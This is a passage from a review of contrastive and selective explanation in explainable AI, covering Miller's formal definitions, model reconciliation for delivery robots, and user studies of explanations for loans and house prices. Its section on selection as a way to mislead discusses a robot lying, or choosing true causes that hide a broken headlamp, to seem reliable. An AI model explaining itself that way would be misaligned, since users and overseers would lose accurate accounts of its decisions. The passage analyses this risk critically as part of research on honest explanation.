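Miller used structural causal models to make the difference condition precise enough for a computer. Such a model consists of variables, some with values set from outside the model and the rest with values determined by equations from other variables. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used these models to define an actual cause. Roughly, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an event if both are true, the event would not have happened had $X$ taken some other value while certain other variables stayed as they were, and $X = x$ contains nothing superfluous. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause.

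Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. The first compares what happened with something that didn't, as in "Why did the robot take the long corridor rather than the short one?" The second compares two things that happened, as in "Why did the robot take the long corridor this evening, but the short one this morning?"

For "rather than" questions, let $\varphi$ be the fact, $\psi$ the foil, $M$ the model and $u$ the values that come from outside. A contrastive cause is then a pair, $\langle X = x,\; X = y \rangle$, that meets five conditions:

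| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The first half helped to cause the fact | $X = x$ is a partial cause of $\varphi$ in $(M, u)$ |
| The foil did not happen | $(M, u) \models \neg\psi$ |
| The second half would help to cause the foil in some hypothetical situation | $X = y$ is a partial cause of $\psi$ in $(M_{W \leftarrow w}, u)$ |
| The two halves have nothing in common | $(X = x) \cap (X = y) = \emptyset$ |
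| Nothing more can be added to the pair | $X$ is maximal |

In the third condition, $W \leftarrow w$ means that someone sets some of the variables to new values by hand. This supplies the second case missing from Lipton's thermometer example. The fourth condition is the difference condition. For the delivery robot, the pair is the map entry for the fire door, ⟨locked, unlocked⟩. The parcel's address helps cause both the fact and the foil, but the fourth condition excludes it because the address is the same in both.

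"But" questions are simpler because the second situation actually happened, so nobody has to invent it. The answer must pair a partial cause of what happened this evening with a partial cause of what happened this morning. As before, the two causes must not overlap and must leave nothing out. If someone updated the robot's software at noon, the answer can also include a change in the equations. Miller found no earlier work in explainable AI on such questions, although people do ask them. In a study by Wang and colleagues, some intensive care doctors wanted to see past patients who had looked similar but had received a different diagnosis.

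### Why a spider and not a beetle?

The program in the invented dialogue relies on five features, which Miller sets out in a deliberately simple table:

| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stinger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Eyes | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Compound eyes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wings | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A full explanation of the label "spider" would have to cite all five features. An explanation of why the program chose "spider" and not "beetle" can leave out only the stinger, which neither animal has, because the two differ in number of legs, number of eyes, type of eyes and number of wings.

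Contrast is much more useful when the animals are more alike. A bee and a fly differ only in the stinger and the wings, and a fly and a beetle differ only in the number of eyes. This fits Lipton's remark, quoted by Miller, that a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories. When the two have little in common, asking for the difference hardly shortens the answer.

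In the dialogue, the program mentions only the legs. The definition does not justify that choice. Changing any one of the spider's features would stop the program from answering "spider", so each of the four differences counts as a contrastive cause in its own right:

$$\langle L{=}8, L{=}6\rangle,\quad \langle E{=}8, E{=}2\rangle,\quad \langle C{=}\text{no}, C{=}\text{yes}\rangle,\quad \langle W{=}0, W{=}2\rangle$$

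Contrast narrows the list of causes, but the explainer needs further criteria to choose among those that remain. The legs might be the best thing to mention, for example, because a person can easily count them.

Changing only the number of legs would not have produced the foil, either. The program outputs "unknown" for any combination that is not in the table, so it would label a six-legged animal with eight simple eyes and no wings "unknown", not a beetle. Miller proved that replacing all the contrastive causes together does bring about the foil, if they are consistent with each other. Here, that means changing all four features. "It has eight legs, not six" therefore answers the question correctly but does not list every change needed to get the other label.

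### What the listener already knows

A cause is worth mentioning only if the listener doesn't know about it. Miller therefore defined a contrastive explanation as a contrastive cause that the listener is unsure of. The set $K$ of situations that the listener considers possible represents this uncertainty. Suppose the program labels a spider that has lost a leg as "unknown". The listener knows that the spider has eight eyes and no stinger, but not how many legs it has, and asks why the label isn't "spider". The explanation is ⟨7 legs, 8 legs⟩.

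McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, noticed that this part of the definition relied on an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern had since replaced. They tested it on the example of a forest fire. Lightning is enough to start the fire, and so is a dropped match if someone has spilled benzine. The listener is certain that lightning struck and doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match, but is sure that if someone did, there was benzine on the ground.

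The sensible answer to "Why is there a fire rather than no fire?" is lightning, but Miller's contrastive definition requires something the listener doesn't already know. It therefore accepts "because nobody dropped a match", which McAreavey and Liu call seemingly nonsensical. The early definition gave a milder version of this result, since it allowed "lightning and no match", which includes the lightning as well as the irrelevant detail about the match.

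They proposed two replacements. One uses Halpern's newer definition. The other uses a definition by the philosopher Jan Borner, which calls an explanation "actual" if the listener is certain of it and "potential" if the listener is unsure.

| Definition | Accepted reasons for the fire |
|---|---|
| Miller's original | A match, no match, benzine, no benzine |
| Variant based on Halpern's newer definition | A match, lightning, the fire itself |
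| Variant based on Borner, potential | A match, benzine |
| Variant based on Borner, actual | Lightning, the fire itself |

Both variants rule out the nonsensical explanations, although they still allow the fire as an explanation of itself. They differ in how much the listener must work out. In the non-contrastive case, Halpern's newer definition accepts the match alone, because the listener can deduce that there was benzine. Borner objected that this gives people riddles to solve, and would mention both the match and the benzine.

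The same assumption causes a problem in the spider example. A listener who knows the whole table can deduce all five features from the label "spider". Miller's original definition, strictly applied, would leave nothing to tell this listener, although a real person might still want to hear about the legs. A robot that used such a definition would need to estimate realistically what the porter has worked out, not just what the porter could work out in principle.

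### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because both involve something that didn't happen. "Why didn't the robot take the short corridor?" is a contrastive question about an outcome that didn't happen, while "What would the robot have done if its map had listed the door as unlocked?" is a counterfactual question about a possible cause that didn't happen. Miller adds to the confusion by calling "rather than" questions "counterfactual questions", because their foil is hypothetical.

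Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues, who tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between balls. People looked along the path that a ball would have taken if another ball had not hit it. This suggests that people imagine alternative causes when they judge what caused an event, but it doesn't show that their why-questions contain a foil.

In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation is usually an altered input. McAreavey and Liu give the standard form. If a classifier $f$ assigns the label $y$ to the input $x$, the explanation is another input $x'$ for which

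$$f(x') = y', \quad y' \neq y$$

Many inputs may qualify, so the program picks one by a rule, such as choosing the smallest change. McAreavey and Liu note that these rules often have little theoretical or empirical justification. If any other label is acceptable, the smallest change to the spider is to remove one leg, which changes the label to "unknown". This is a correct counterfactual explanation, but it doesn't help someone who expected a beetle.

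Setting $y'$ to "beetle" specifies the foil, and the program would then return a beetle's full list of features, which are six legs, no stinger, two compound eyes and two wings. To give a contrastive explanation, it still has to compare the two animals, leave out the stinger, which neither has, and state the remaining differences. Miller found that most systems that answer "why not?" questions skip this step. It may be trivial to program, but without it, readers have to find the differences themselves.

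### Objections to the contrastive view

Some why-questions may have no foil. Miller reports this objection from the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious. A plain question calls for an unbroken chain of causes. A visitor who has never seen a delivery robot and asks why it is driving around the building may just want to know how it came to be there.

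Treating the foil as simply "not $P$" would preserve the claim that every why-question has a foil, but it wouldn't shorten the answer. As Lipton showed, explaining why $P$ happened rather than not $P$ amounts to giving all the causes of $P$. Miller's better option, borrowed from Hilton, is to compare $P$ with what normally happens. For example, a program that diagnoses glaucoma could compare the patient with typical people without the disease. This works when there is a normal case and the listener wants to hear about it. An accident investigator, however, may need the whole chain of causes, and the survey is explicitly about everyday explanations.

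A more practical problem is that people often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, they may be wondering why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door instead. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would have been a reason for that too.

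A robot can make the same mistake. A porter who asks, "Why did you go that way?" may want to know why the robot didn't take the short corridor, or why it didn't wait for the lift. If the robot guesses wrong, its answer can be true and faithful but still irrelevant. Miller suggests that a system could ask for the foil, or infer it from what would normally happen or from a person's gaze and gestures. People are good at guessing foils from language and tone of voice, but Miller admits that a machine may find it difficult or even impossible to get this information. The formal definition takes the foil as given, so it doesn't help the robot identify it.

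Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "Why $P$ rather than $Q$?" means "Why $P$ and not $Q$?", so one could answer it by explaining $P$ and pointing out that $P$ ruled out $Q$. Lipton replied with the example of two patients, Smith and Jones. Smith developed paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones did not. Smith's illness did not rule out Jones's, so Temple's kind of answer would make no sense here. Yet we can explain the contrast well by saying that only Smith had untreated syphilis. Miller adds that people can often answer a contrastive question without knowing all the causes. Someone who has only counted an animal's wings can say that the program called it a bee rather than a fly because it has four wings, not two.

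These replies defeat Temple's version, but a later proof by McAreavey and Liu partly supports the idea behind it. They showed that when fact and foil are incompatible, Miller's definition and both of their own variants are equivalent to taking a plain explanation of the fact and a plain explanation of the foil in a hypothetical situation, then keeping the parts that differ. Contrast then looks more like a filter for plain explanations than a separate kind of explanation. A designer's contrastive explanations can therefore be no better than the definition of plain explanation they rely on, as the forest fire example showed.

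Even if people explain things to each other by contrast, machines may not have to. Miller argues that people treat machines as if they had human traits and will therefore expect human kinds of explanation from them. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and a circle described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. But the explanations people expect may not serve them well. Miller even suggests that if the goal is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the true cause, which would be a poor rule for a robot whose users need to know when it is wrong.

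The better argument for contrastive explanations doesn't depend on human habits. A contrastive answer can spare the machine from tracing every cause and the listener from hearing them all. The foil, which is the alternative the listener asks about, also shows where their understanding of the system differs from how it works. Experiments are needed to test whether people then make better decisions.

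A contrastive explanation can still be unfaithful. The false answer about the cleaning trolley is contrastive too, so designers have to check separately that the difference a robot cites is the one that decided its route.

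## Choosing which causes to tell the listener

A spider differs from a beetle in four of the features that Miller's imaginary program uses, and contrast alone gives no reason to mention the legs rather than the eyes. A robot has the same problem whenever several things kept it from doing what the listener expected. Miller's survey reviews experiments on how people choose among causes. Many of them measured which event people imagined undoing rather than which one they would mention in an explanation, and they often used stories about accidents or crimes. The experiments are a good source of ideas for robots but don't show that those ideas work.

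### What people pick out

People tend to pick abnormal events. Kahneman and Tversky had people read about a Mr Jones who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car. Participants imagined that they were Jones's relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". When Jones took an unusual route home in the story, they tended to undo the route. When he took his normal route but left early, they more often undid the early departure. They did not simply undo the least probable event, so a program that ranked causes by rarity would not reproduce their choices. Participants who instead imagined being the teenager's relatives more often undid something the teenager had done.

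People also prefer causes that someone could have controlled. In a story by Girotto and colleagues, Mr Bianchi comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, and she later dies. Four things delayed him, including his decision to stop at a bar. Participants overwhelmingly chose to mentally undo that decision, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was normal for him. They were less inclined to undo a stop he could hardly avoid, such as one caused by an asthma attack.

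Intention also affects which causes people prefer in an explanation. Hilton and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of a car accident on an icy road. Depending on the version, the ice came from water someone had sprayed there deliberately, water someone had left there by mistake, or a storm. People rated the deliberate act as a better explanation than the mistake, and the mistake as better than the storm. By this standard, the delivery robot should perhaps say that the caretaker marked the fire door as locked. The porter would then know whom to ask, but might blame the caretaker for a routine update.

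The criteria of necessity, sufficiency and robustness come mainly from philosophers' arguments. Peter Lipton argued that people prefer a necessary cause. For example, beetles might grow long wings at a certain temperature if they have either of two mutations. The temperature explains the long wings better than either mutation does, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. James Woodward argued that people also like a cause that is sufficient by itself, such as a third mutation that lengthens the wings at any temperature. A robust cause would still have produced the effect if other conditions had been somewhat different.

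These criteria can conflict. Suppose the delivery robot's map lists the fire door as locked, and its headlamp is also broken, which would have kept it out of the unlit short corridor anyway. Each problem is sufficient to rule out the corridor, but neither is necessary. Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of responsibility for such cases:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. If the headlamp worked, the door's responsibility would be 1. With the headlamp broken, someone would have to repair it before the door made any difference, so the door and the headlamp each score 1/2. In an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, this measure was better than two simpler models at predicting how people shared out responsibility in a team game. The measure doesn't distinguish the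 door from the headlamp, but abnormality does, because the door is locked every evening and the headlamp usually works.

### The rules of conversation

Hilton divided explaining into two stages, finding the causes and then presenting them to a listener. The second stage is a conversation, so Hilton argued that it should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims. Under these maxims, a speaker says only what they believe and have evidence for, gives as much information as the listener needs and no more, stays relevant, and is clear. An explainer who follows them leaves out causes that the listener already knows.

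People choose causes to suit the listener without being told to. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone who supposedly knew about George's background, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. The participants chose abnormal causes that they thought the listener didn't know about.

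Saying too much can also mislead. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. People apparently assume that a speaker mentions something for a reason. If a robot adds its battery level to an answer about a locked door, the porter may think the battery affected its route.

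### The smallest change to the listener's model

To apply Hilton's rule, a robot needs some representation of what the listener believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, gave it two planning models, its own model $M^R$ and an estimate of the listener's model, $M^H$. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in its own model but may look wasteful or impossible in the listener's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the listener's model that makes $\pi^*$ the cheapest plan there too. The best explanation, which they call "minimally complete", uses the fewest corrections:

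$$\min_{\widehat{M}}\ \bigl|\Gamma(\widehat{M})\,\Delta\,\Gamma(M^H)\bigr| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*,\widehat{M}) = C^*_{\widehat{M}}$$

$\widehat{M}$ is the listener's model after the explanation. $\Gamma$ splits a model into single facts, and $\Delta$ gives the facts on which two models differ. $C(\pi^*,\widehat{M})$ is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model, and $C^*_{\widehat{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every correction must agree with the robot's own model, so the robot cannot make up an obstacle.

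Suppose the delivery robot can take the short corridor (40 metres), go through the canteen (60 metres) or take the long corridor (80 metres). According to its map, the fire door in the short corridor is locked, the canteen is closed, and someone has moved the office printer, but the porter doesn't know any of this.

| What the robot tells the porter | Cheapest route in the porter's model |
|---|---|
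| Nothing | Short corridor, 40 m |
| The fire door is locked | Canteen, 60 m |
| The canteen is closed | Short corridor, 40 m |
| The fire door is locked and the canteen is closed | Long corridor, 80 m |

The robot should therefore mention the door and the canteen but not the printer. It needs both to justify its route against every alternative. If the porter had asked only about the short corridor, the door would be enough.

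A minimal explanation can stop working when the listener learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If the listener knows none of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm, "I have to tuck my arm before I move" is enough. But if the listener later hears that the torso must be down as well, the plan looks wrong again, because it seems to lack a step for lowering the torso. A "monotonic" explanation avoids this by including enough facts that no later correction can undermine it, in this case that the torso must be down and that tucking the arm lowers it.

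In tests on standard planning problems, minimally complete explanations were sometimes much shorter than a full list of differences. In one set of problems, where the two models differed in ten ways, the explanations contained only two or three corrections. In another, they contained four or five corrections out of a possible five. Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. As the number of differences rose from three to ten, the search time for one problem increased from 18 seconds to almost two hours.

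There may also be more than one shortest explanation. If the headlamp is broken and the door is locked, for instance, either fact alone explains why the robot avoided the short corridor, and the formula ranks them equally. But according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

### What people did with these explanations

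Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with people in a follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. It used an imaginary search-and-rescue mission in which rubble had made one team member's map out of date. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained their routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Twelve of them were free to choose how much to say, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

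This counts against the claim that people naturally select a few causes. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the full lists were fairly short and that nobody had a time limit, so people may select causes mainly when giving them all would take too long.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for an incorrect one and five for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations mostly judged the routes correctly. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. But every route was passable, so these results don't show that the explanations would help people notice when a robot was about to take a route blocked by rubble.

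People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. A robot that explains only the actions it thinks the listener won't expect would disappoint these people. Matching expectations can also mean taking a worse route. Routes that looked best on the human's map had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed an explanation averaging 2.5 corrections.

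### Explaining only the steps that matter

A robot that has to explain a long route can also select by leaving out most of the steps. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tried this with a simulated robot on a grid map. They explain a step only if it happens in a critical state, a situation in which the choice of action makes a large difference. To find these states, they first calculate the expected result of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

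$$\omega(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a,s')\,\rho_{s'}$$

$\delta(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the robot ends up in state $s'$, and $\rho_{s'}$ is the value of being there, in this case the expected distance to the destination. A state is critical if its highest and lowest values of $\omega$ differ by more than a chosen threshold $\alpha$:

$$\max_a \omega(s,a) - \min_a \omega(s,a) > \alpha$$

At grid square 10, the robot can go east or south. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The expected distances to the destination are about 5.556 from the square to the east, 10 from the square to the south, and 6.667 from square 10 itself:

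$$\omega(\text{east}) = 0.9 \times 5.556 + 0.1 \times 6.667 = 5.667$$

$$\omega(\text{south}) = 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6.667 = 9.667$$

The difference is 4. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0, so square 10 is critical and the robot explains why it goes east.

The choice of formula affects what the listener hears. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) compares the best action with the average one, while Chen and colleagues' formula compares it with the worst. Suppose a robot has four possible actions, three worth 10 points and one worth nothing. The best action is worth 10 points more than the worst, but only 2.5 more than the average. Chen and colleagues' formula would therefore flag every place where the robot could do something clearly bad, even if it had several good options.

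Chen and colleagues also give two kinds of reason for a step. Their "responsibility", which differs from Chockler and Halpern's measure of the same name, is an action's value minus the lowest value available in the same state. At square 10, going south scores 9.667 − 5.667 = 4 and going east scores 0. When the goal is a short route, the score is the extra distance that an action is expected to add, so the robot prefers the action with the lower score and says that it "leads to the shortest route".

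"Constrictiveness" concerns how many choices an action leaves open. The program counts the actions available at the critical states that the robot could still reach, and gets four for east and two for south. A higher count means a less constrictive action, so the robot says that going east "leads to the most flexible future route".

One hundred people recruited online saw routes on three maps, each with seven types of explanation, and rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct. They rated their understanding higher when the robot gave either reason for a step than when it only stated the step. The shortest-route reason also raised trust, but the flexibility reason hardly did. People understood and trusted the explanation less when the robot described only its critical steps than when it described the whole route. The full list was preferred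 by 57.7 percent, and the critical steps alone by 26.3 percent.

Chen and colleagues are more positive in the abstract, where they report that contrastive explanations can improve understanding and trust while reducing mental effort. But in the results section, they acknowledge that the version combining critical steps with both reasons did not improve understanding as they had predicted. When people chose between this version and explanations using only one of the three ideas, 28.7 percent preferred it, barely more than the 27 percent who chose the flexibility reason alone. The evidence for reduced effort is that people answered questions about the shorter explanations faster, but this could simply be because they had less to read.

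The analysis probably also overstates how certain the differences are, because it treated all 2,100 ratings as independent even though each person rated 21 explanations. Nobody had to predict the robot's behaviour, so the study can't show whether people given the critical steps actually knew less or only felt that they did.

Selection worked better in a small test that measured predictions. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, Persiani and Hellström (2025) had a simulated warehouse robot choose which steps to mention by how informative each would be to the listener. The most informative steps are in the robot's plan but rare in the other plans the listener thinks possible. "I will grab a red circle" is therefore more useful than "I will navigate to the central corridor", which fits almost any plan.

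Ten people tried to guess the robot's goal from three options as it revealed more of its plan. When the robot gave the most informative steps first, they were right 85 percent of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan. They needed almost the whole plan to do as well when it described the steps in order. This is partly because the goal was to collect certain objects and leave by a certain door, and the most informative steps named them. The experiment shows that a robot should mention its goal early, but it doesn't show that people understood why the robot chose its route.

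### Robots that infer what the listener believes

Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the robot already had the listener's model, and that the listener could work out the best plan from it. Neither assumption is realistic for a porter. If the delivery robot wrongly assumes that the porter knows the canteen is closed, it will mention only the fire door, and the porter will wonder why it didn't go through the canteen.

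*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a complete model by working from the listener's question. The robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, a language model searches the robot's records to check, in a fixed order, whether they include that type of object, whether the action is possible after all, whether the robot has detected the cup, and whether some other condition is blocking the action. The robot then explains the mismatch it found.

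The user can also disagree. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. The porter needs this option because the delivery robot's map is wrong about the fire door. Without it, model reconciliation would replace the porter's correct belief with the robot's mistake. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also proposes a dialogue in which the person and the robot can correct each other. However, a mistaken user could introduce errors into a correct map.

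Besch and colleagues tested their system on 40 recorded or staged situations, running each three times. Its explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to detect an object, and in 79 percent of cases where some other condition blocked an action. Many of the errors came from obscure labels in the robot's records. For example, the language model sometimes mistook a kitchen cabinet labelled "ikea_bagganas" for an Ikea bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual terms raised the score to 92 percent. These scores average the judgements of one of the researchers and the language model that wrote the explanations. Their judgements agreed closely, but no users took part, so it is still unknown whether the system correctly infers what real users believe.

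Studies of other robots that model people's beliefs have different gaps. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating this ability, which psychologists call theory of mind, as a form of explainable AI. The paper checks eight earlier studies against seven criteria for explanations. None of the eight examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning or reported how many interactions succeeded and how many failed.

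The rest of their scoring is less informative. For instance, Bauer and colleagues counted a study as having evaluated consistency if it had at least 100 participants, but the number of participants doesn't show whether a robot gives the same explanation twice. They also ran no experiment of their own. Their main point still holds, because a robot that knows what a listener believes can more easily produce a convincing explanation, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

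### Selection as a way to mislead

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. If researchers judge explanations by how people respond to them, they may reward persuasion without noticing. Experiments described in Miller's survey show how this could happen. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and people preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate ones. Lombrozo found that people often preferred the simpler explanation of a patient's symptoms even when they had information that made the more complicated one more likely.

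A robot that models its listener could also lie. If the short corridor and the canteen route began at the same doorway, the delivery robot could say that this doorway was locked, which would replace two true statements with a single false one. Chakraborti and colleagues' method forbids this, but they note that a planner without that rule could deceive people.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people about a similar white lie in a rescue team. People tended to be firmly for or against this and other kinds of manipulation. They were most accepting of the white lie when a human told it to a robot, which about 60 percent favoured. Support among the other groups fell when they learned that the teammate would probably find out. This was a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how people would react after a robot had lied to them.

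A ban on false statements doesn't prevent a misleading selection of true ones. The robot with the broken headlamp can say that the fire door is locked, an explanation that is true according to its map, contrastive and as short as possible. The porter has the map corrected, but the next evening the robot takes the long corridor again because its headlamp is still broken. A company that wanted its robots to seem reliable might prefer this explanation. Selecting causes by abnormality would have revealed the broken headlamp, so the risk of misleading the listener depends on the selection criterion and who chooses it.

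A listener can ask about causes the robot left out. The porter can ask whether the robot would take the short corridor if the door were open, and an honest robot would then have to mention the headlamp. People seem to like this. In *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020) let people choose how much detail they wanted and ask why the robot had not done something else. Of the 88 people whose answers they analysed, 83 percent liked being able to ask questions. Participants were more satisfied with these explanations than with a plain list of steps, but reported understanding both about equally well.

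However, the system's answers contained little new information. Whatever step people asked about, it replied that the step was part of the best plan for the chosen objective and that other actions could not guarantee that objective. A porter who questioned such a robot repeatedly might never learn about the headlamp.

Listeners also have to suspect that something is missing from an explanation. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, 72 people judged programs that played the video game Pong. Some saw an example of a program making the wrong move in a critical state, and they rated it as much less trustworthy. Others saw a set of critical states that lacked an important one because the program had not recognised it as critical. Their ratings were not significantly lower than those from people who saw the complete set, although they tended to take control from the program slightly more often.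 A robot that chooses what to tell people by its own estimate of what matters will leave out the dangers it has failed to recognise, and people may not notice.

People sometimes notice when an explanation leaves something out. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on a program that recommended songs. People who received accurate but incomplete explanations asked for clarification more often and liked those explanations least. Complete explanations with some inaccuracies gave people a better understanding of the program than these did, but reduced trust. However, song recommendations are low-stakes, and users can judge the program for themselves by listening to the songs, whereas the porter can't see that the headlamp is broken until someone tries to switch it on.

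Herman suggests producing explanations in two steps. A program would first write the most faithful description it can, and researchers would check it with formal tests. The program would simplify the description for a particular listener only after this check. The porter would still hear one sentence about the door, but a technician could compare it with the full description and find the headlamp.

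## Whether contrast and selection help people judge automated decisions

People preferred hearing about a robot's whole route to hearing only its critical steps. Other researchers have tested contrastive and selective explanations of automated decisions about loans, house prices, exercise and driving, and their results seem to conflict.

Miller's argument suggests two predictions. If people naturally ask why one thing happened rather than another, they should like contrastive answers and find them easy to understand. If the foil shows where a listener's understanding goes wrong, an answer that addresses that foil should leave the listener knowing more. The second prediction applies only if the explanation uses the foil the listener has in mind.

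### Which explanations people rank highest

Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, gave 698 people recruited online one of six written scenarios. These described a refused loan, a late arrival predicted by a driving app, a good or bad medical result, and a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. Each person then ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed all the causes. Three were short and contrastive:

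- what would have had to be different about the person (the counterfactual explanation)
- how the person differed from someone with the opposite outcome
- how the person's situation differed from an earlier time when the outcome was different

The other two compared the person with people who had received the same outcome, one briefly and one in detail.

Overall, people rated the complete explanation highest for sufficient detail, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and general preference. They rated the counterfactual explanation second to last for detail and understandability. But the order varied by scenario. For the refused loan, people preferred the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant. For the late arrival, they rated a comparison with their usual, snow-free journey about as highly as the complete explanation.

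Ahn and Alikhani conclude that the value of contrast depends on context, which fits these results. Their discussion is harder to reconcile with the results. They write that contrast worked less well for time-sensitive decisions and win-or-lose outcomes, but it did comparatively well for the late arrival and the refused loan, which were such cases.

People's comments suggest a problem with selection. In 135 responses, people mentioned factors they considered important or irrelevant, and they tended to like explanations that cited the factors they already thought important. One person wrote that being unemployed was the critical problem and no other reason mattered. A short explanation that confirms such a belief will probably rank well even if the system gave more weight to another factor.

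The design may also have favoured the complete explanation, because participants saw the full list of causes next to the short answer and could see what the short answer left out. Someone given only the short answer couldn't make that comparison. Participants also didn't have to make or predict any decisions, so their rankings don't show which explanation taught them most.

Some people need more than a short explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several types of explanation of a credit decision, including contrastive ones. The nine who completed the questionnaire generally found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample is too small to rank the types. State and colleagues argue that a lender can't satisfy European data protection law by revealing as little as possible, because applicants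 need enough information to contest the decision. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether the bank used their age at all, even if a higher income would have been enough to get the loan.

### Counterfactuals for loans and house prices

In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, 288 people decided whether to approve eight loan applications, after practising on eight others. One group had no help, and another saw only the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw this information and one kind of explanation: similar applications, a chart of how much each factor counted, a rule, or counterfactuals (three altered versions of the application, with the changes highlighted).

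People found the counterfactuals harder to understand than the charts. They may still have made better decisions with the counterfactuals, but the evidence is weak. Cau and Spano set a strict significance threshold of 0.01 for their planned test of accuracy, and neither result met it. The p-value was 0.015 for counterfactuals and 0.035 for charts.

A later, unplanned analysis separated the loans on which the AI was right from those on which it was wrong. It estimated an effect of 0.87 for counterfactuals and an adjustment of −0.84 for loans on which the AI was right. These figures are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct decision. If the first figure describes the loans on which the AI was wrong, as the wording suggests, the effect on the others was only

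$$0.87 - 0.84 = 0.03$$

An increase of 0.87 more than doubles the odds of a correct decision. On this reading, people who saw counterfactuals were much better at rejecting bad advice and about as good at accepting good advice, so their trust was better calibrated. But the AI was wrong about only three of the eight loans, so the result needs repeating with more cases.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested two kinds of counterfactual on 236 people who estimated house prices. A point counterfactual describes a single altered house, such as one with 95 square metres instead of 80, whose predicted price would pass a certain threshold. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 110 square metres. A third group saw scores for the importance of each feature, and a fourth saw no explanation.

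In the first task, people saw the AI's price and any explanation before estimating the true price. Those given interval counterfactuals came significantly closer than those given no explanation. Those given point counterfactuals did not, although a smaller benefit is possible (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the types of explanation, so the experiment does not show that intervals work better than points, although they write that their results "firmly establish the superiority of interval-based explanations".

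It is also doubtful that this task measured understanding. People generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so someone could improve just by moving their estimate closer to the AI's price. The second task was a better test because people had to predict the AI's price for a house without seeing that price or an explanation. None of the explanations made a significant difference to these predictions.

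In the third task, people chose whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. When they could see all ten features of the house, those who had received interval counterfactuals chose the AI more often than those with no explanation. The groups did not differ when three features were hidden. Choosing the AI more often shows greater reliance on it, which isn't the same as calibrated trust.

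### Anticipating the listener's mistake

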